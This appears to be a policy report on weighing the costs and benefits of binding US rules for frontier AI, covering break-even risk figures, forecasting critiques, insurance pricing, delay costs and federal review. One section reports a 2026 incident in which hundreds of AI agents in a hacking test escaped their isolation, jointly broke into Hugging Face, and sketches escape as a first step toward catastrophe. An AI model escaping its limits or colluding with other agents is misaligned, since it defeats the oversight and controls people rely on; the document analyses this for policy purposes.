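### What a frontier safety rule would have to achieve

Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion is public spending. A rule could instead make frontier developers pay for safety work on the same scale, $1 billion a year. The table shows how much that rule would have to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe to break even. It also shows the break-even reduction for the Commerce Department's reporting proposal, using the upper cost that Rinehart reported, about $12 million a year.

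| Yearly cost of the rule | Cut needed for a $100 billion disaster | Cut needed for a $16 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 16,000 |

These figures are the risk reductions the rules would need to break even, not evidence that either rule would achieve them. If the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000, the $1 billion rule must remove about 6 percent of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the rule costs more than it saves even if it removes the risk entirely. For a $100 billion disaster, the rule's supporters would have to believe that the yearly chance is already at least 1 in 100.

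### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the probabilities in such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory of AI from which to derive a probability. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how good a forecaster is at judging events this rare. They recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

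The estimates are fragile. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the wording of a question changed slightly. Ord gets his 10 percent for AI by multiplying two judgements, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who halves both gets 2.5 percent. The errors may not cancel out, because people who choose to study AI catastrophes probably worry about them more than others do.

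Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates often need only exceed some low value. This is a good answer for cheap policies. The case for a reporting rule that breaks even at 1 in 1.3 million doesn't depend on whether the true risk is 1 percent or 10 percent, although its supporters still have to show that reports reduce the risk. The objection is much stronger for expensive policies, because nobody has good enough evidence to tell a risk of 2.5 percent from a risk of 10 percent. In Jones's corrected formula, the lower risk justifies spending less than 1 percent of GDP a year, and the higher one justifies nearly 16 percent.

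### Scenarios and insurance prices

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a single guess about catastrophic AI risk with an organised procedure. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly.

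The model is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. Writing such scenarios forces people to consider unprecedented disasters. It can also calm exaggerated fears, because a scenario that requires many steps often turns out to be unlikely.

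The precedent covers only part of the problem. The Atlanta question concerns only the size of the loss, not its probability. Insurers can also use known physics to work out where the caesium would go, whereas both the path and the damage of an AI catastrophe are uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about its costs, their procedure can beat estimates based on past events alone. That is a reason to try it, but the proof does not provide a probability for any AI disaster.

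An insurer with its own money at stake might take more care over the estimate. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers could make frontier developers safer by charging them according to their risk and refusing to cover careless ones. He thinks this is unlikely without government help, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. He favours requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly.

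Even then, a premium would give a regulator only part of the information it needs. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays up to $1 billion, then, ignoring overheads, it evidently puts the annual probability of a full payout at about 1 in 1,000. But the insurer loses the same amount whether the disaster does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, so the premium does not reflect how far the damage might exceed the policy's limit. Insurers may also underprice policies to win customers, as Trout acknowledges they have in other markets.

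### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test's designers had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

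Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Because of the break-in, one kind of event now belongs in the last group. The break-in is good evidence about how often agents escape their limits, but much weaker evidence about how bad the worst escape could be.

Small incidents provide little evidence about how often large ones occur. Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million, and losses follow one of the two heavy-tailed distributions described earlier, with x now in millions of dollars. Under the distribution with the thinner tail (1/x), one incident in 100,000 costs more than $100 billion. Under the one with the heavier tail (1/√x), one in 316 does. Suppose also that ten incidents occur and none costs more than $1 billion. The probability of this outcome is 99 percent with the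 thinner tail and 73 percent with the heavier one. The ten incidents are therefore only weak evidence for the thinner tail, even though an incident is more than 300 times as likely to cost over $100 billion under the heavier one.

Analysts can still use incidents to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, much as engineers use near misses at reactors. A catastrophe might require agents to escape a test, stay undetected, obtain the means to do great harm and then use them. If analysts had put the yearly chance of the first step at 5 percent and now consider it almost certain, their estimate for the whole sequence should rise about twentyfold, as long as the later steps are no less likely than before. The break-in provides little evidence of how likely those later steps are. The current frequency of such incidents may also be a poor guide to next year's, because it depends on how many agents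 companies run and how capable they are.

### What slower progress would cost

The benefits that an AI rule delays could be worth far more than the cost of complying with it. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation could deny people cures and other products that would improve or extend their lives.

Jones's growth model gives a rough estimate of how much risk reduction would justify delaying AI. With risk aversion of 2, delaying AI's jump to 10 percent growth by a year costs each person about 0.65 of a year's consumption, or $26,000 at the $40,000 a year he uses. A one-month delay costs about $2,200 a person, or $740 billion across the United States, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 6,000. If AI raised growth only to 3 percent, a one-month delay would cost about $650 a person.

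The loss from delay is much greater if AI also halves the death rate, preventing about 1.7 million American deaths a year. A year's delay must then lower the risk of extinction by roughly 0.65 percentage points to be worthwhile. These figures assume that the benefits begin as soon as people use the technology, and that the rule delays all the benefits. The loss is far smaller if a rule holds back one company's model for a month while customers use a rival's model.

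Delay can also prolong danger. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that society may be passing through a period in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to protect itself well. In that case, faster growth might lower total risk by shortening the period.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the risk from having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of each new advance, which is the same however quickly the advance comes. If the first adds 1 percentage point of risk a month and the second adds 10 points in all, reaching a given level of capability in ten months carries about 20 points of risk. Taking 15 months carries about 25 points, so the slower pace is riskier unless safety researchers use the extra time to cut that total by at least a fifth.

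Developers might avoid the delay by taking computing power for safety research from their customers instead of from model development. In Gan's main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. The starting figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so they don't show how large the risk is. But the comparison gives regulators a reason to ask who would supply the computing power before they assume that more safety research must slow progress.

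## How a binding frontier AI rule would fare in US federal review

As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires developers of frontier models to have them tested or audited, or to hold back a release. Regulators have to weigh audits against delay only if someone proposes a rule.

### What exists in December 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes cooperation voluntary for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.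 The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the administration to publish the framework it drew up for these reviews.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

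A White House task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the task force's report will cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

Members of Congress have gone further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys their bills. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a plan for NSA reviews, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft bill that the developer Anthropic has shared with members.

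| Proposal | Main requirement | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and incident reports | The Commerce Secretary can order a halt if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release, for 30 to 60 days | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in November |
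| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | A ban on releasing superintelligence | Introduced in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, published safety plans and regular outside evaluation | Only a federal judge can order a halt, at Commerce's request | Not introduced |

None of these measures required a cost-benefit analysis. The June order sets up a voluntary scheme, the accord is a promise by companies, and Congress can pass a law without such an analysis. But a regulation the Commerce Department wrote under one of the bills would normally need one.

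On 16 November, the department published a binding interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The rule controls access to hardware and does not address whether a model is safe.

### A hypothetical audit rule

Suppose Commerce proposed a rule requiring every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an outside safety auditor each year. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If ten companies each spent $5 million a year, the rule would cost $50 million a year, the same as the rule in the running example. To break even, it would also have to cut the yearly probability of disaster by 1 in 2,000.

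The accord complicates the baseline. Suppose six of the ten companies signed it and would pay for equally good audits without a rule. The rule then adds only $20 million a year, and the required cut falls to 1 in 5,000. But that cut has to come from auditing the other four companies, whose models may be less dangerous. If competition would soon push the signatories to drop their auditors, the analyst should count the full $50 million and the full benefit. The accord is too new for analysts to know which baseline is right.

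### What the department would need

Commerce would first need legal authority. Its 2024 reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Making companies hire auditors goes well beyond collecting information. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department would therefore have good reason to wait for Congress to authorise the rule.

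The June order would not prevent the rule. Its clause on licensing limits only what that part of the order authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' legal powers. An audit is also not a licence if the company can release its model before the auditor reports. But officials would know that the president had just chosen a voluntary scheme.

At a cost of $50 million, the rule might not need a full impact analysis, but the timing of the audit could change this. If companies had to pass the audit before releasing a model, and the delay cost one of them a month of sales worth $100 million, the rule would probably need the full analysis. A yearly audit of models already in use would avoid most of that cost, but it would allow a dangerous model to be released before anyone independent had checked it.

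### OIRA and the exemptions

OIRA would almost certainly review the draft even without a full analysis, because Executive Order 12866 covers rules that raise novel policy questions. Its reviewers could ask what share of the risk an audit removes, which nobody has measured. They would also check the draft against the priorities of President Trump, who currently favours what he calls "self-policing".

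Under Executive Order 14192, Commerce would also have to name ten rules to repeal and keep the audit rule's cost within the department's cost allowance. Whether the rule could avoid these steps depends on the exemptions, which are worded differently.

| Requirement | Exempt subjects | Does the audit rule qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA review | Military and foreign affairs functions, except procurement and trade in non-defence goods | Probably not |
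| Ten-for-one and the cost cap | Military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions | Plausibly, if the audits concern cyberattacks and weapons |
| Public comment before a rule takes effect | Military and foreign affairs functions, or good cause to skip comment | Probably not |

Only the ten-for-one order exempts national security by name. To claim that exemption, Commerce could cite the June order, which describes advanced AI as raising new national security considerations. The claim would be weaker if the audits also covered accidents unrelated to an attack or a weapon. OIRA's administrator can exempt more categories of rules from review, and OMB's director can exempt more from the cap, so an administration that wanted the rule could remove both obstacles.

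A rule requiring companies to submit models to the NSA is more likely to qualify for the military exemption, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. It could also cost more. If a model brings in $100 million a month, a company would lose or delay about $200 million in sales during a 60-day hold, unless it used that time for its own testing. The exemptions could therefore excuse the more expensive rule from analysis but not the cheaper one.

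The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders might also avoid cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 12866 defines a regulation as a statement of general applicability, and an order halting one company's model is not generally applicable.

### What a command from Congress would change

A statute requiring audits would settle whether the agency has the authority to require them. It would not automatically exempt the rule from OIRA review, although an agency facing a legal deadline has to follow the normal procedure only as far as practicable.

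The ten-for-one requirement applies "unless prohibited by law", and a statute that ordered audits without mentioning repeals would not clearly prohibit it. OMB's guidance on the 2017 version of the requirement let agencies meet a statutory deadline first and find the offsetting savings later.

The FRONTIER Act would give its new office 180 days to write regulations, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Two full 90-day OIRA reviews, one of the proposed rule and one of the final rule, would take up all 180 days, leaving no time to draft the rule or read public comments.

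### In court

Despite these exemptions, a developer that did not want to pay to comply could still sue, arguing that Commerce lacked authority or had ignored important costs. Without a clear statute, the argument about authority would probably be the greater threat to the rule. Some of the largest companies might not sue, since OpenAI supports required audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluation.

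The missing benefit figure should be a smaller problem, since courts generally accept a reasoned explanation of why an agency could not quantify something. Sunstein has argued that a court should uphold even a $600 million rule meant to prevent a financial crisis without a break-even analysis, because a crisis does so much harm. His reasoning fits AI less well because financial crises have happened many times, whereas Commerce would first have to show that an AI catastrophe is a credible danger. The summer's break-ins would help show that, although they were far from catastrophic.

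### The 2024 forecast

A 2024 study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, found little reason to expect that cost-benefit requirements alone would stop a frontier AI rule.

Agencies often write the cost-benefit analysis after deciding on the rule, so it rarely changes the decision. OIRA's reviewers can try to improve a weak analysis, but it seldom contains enough for them to argue for a softer rule. One study's guess is that fewer than 15 percent of rules reach OIRA with an analysis good enough to shape them. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of drafts during review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent. If the president's team wants a strict rule, OIRA's staff of about 50 will not normally prevent it.

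About 30 percent of rules challenged in court fail. Two administrative lawyers said in interviews that judges seldom examine the substance of a rule's economic analysis.

The study acknowledged that its evidence was thin, with most judgements resting on two to four sources or conversations and some on only one. It reached no conclusion about whether the agency itself might drop a rule because the analysis looked bad. It also could not predict how a new administration, or judges who depart from precedent, would treat such a rule.

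Several of the study's assumptions no longer hold. The author expected OIRA to be lenient partly because the Biden administration favoured regulation. The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* after the study was written but before it was published. The author foresaw that Trump might bring back cost caps, but doubted that the earlier ones had achieved much. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the earlier caps had not forced three of five agencies to postpone any planned rules, although the Coast Guard put 13 projects aside. This finding is weak evidence about the effects of the much stricter 2025 order.

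The finding that political will usually prevails has held up best. In 2024 it suggested that OIRA would let a strict AI rule through if the White House wanted one, but under a president who prefers voluntary measures, it suggests that even a rule with a good analysis would stall.

### Analysis, procedure or politics?

Cost-benefit analysis is the weakest explanation for why there is no binding rule. Commerce's 2024 proposal ended because Trump revoked the order behind it, and no agency is known to have dropped a frontier AI rule because it failed a cost-benefit test. Officials may have decided not to begin a rulemaking because they could not quantify the benefits, and this is hard to rule out because such a decision would leave little trace. But a cheap audit rule could pass a break-even test on fairly modest assumptions about risk.

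Review procedure is a better explanation, because having to repeal ten rules for each new one and stay under a cost cap gives officials a reason to work on something else. But the president imposed those requirements, and his appointees can grant exemptions from them. The requirements would matter more as an independent cause if they blocked a rule the White House wanted.

The evidence for political choice is more direct. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of access instead of 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last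 month*, 2026). Republican leaders in Congress also focused mostly on supporting innovation (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Trump's choice involves a judgement about costs. The June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" because it would stifle innovation, and a long delay to useful technology could cost far more than an audit. But the order does not estimate that cost or compare it with the risk.

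From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Democrats also have not agreed whether a federal law should replace state ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may advance it without her Republican co-author.

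If such a law passed against the president's wishes, OIRA could seriously obstruct it by holding the regulations for months, as it did with the silica rule. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the audit requirement and its start date in the statute, so that companies would have to hire auditors even if the regulations were late.
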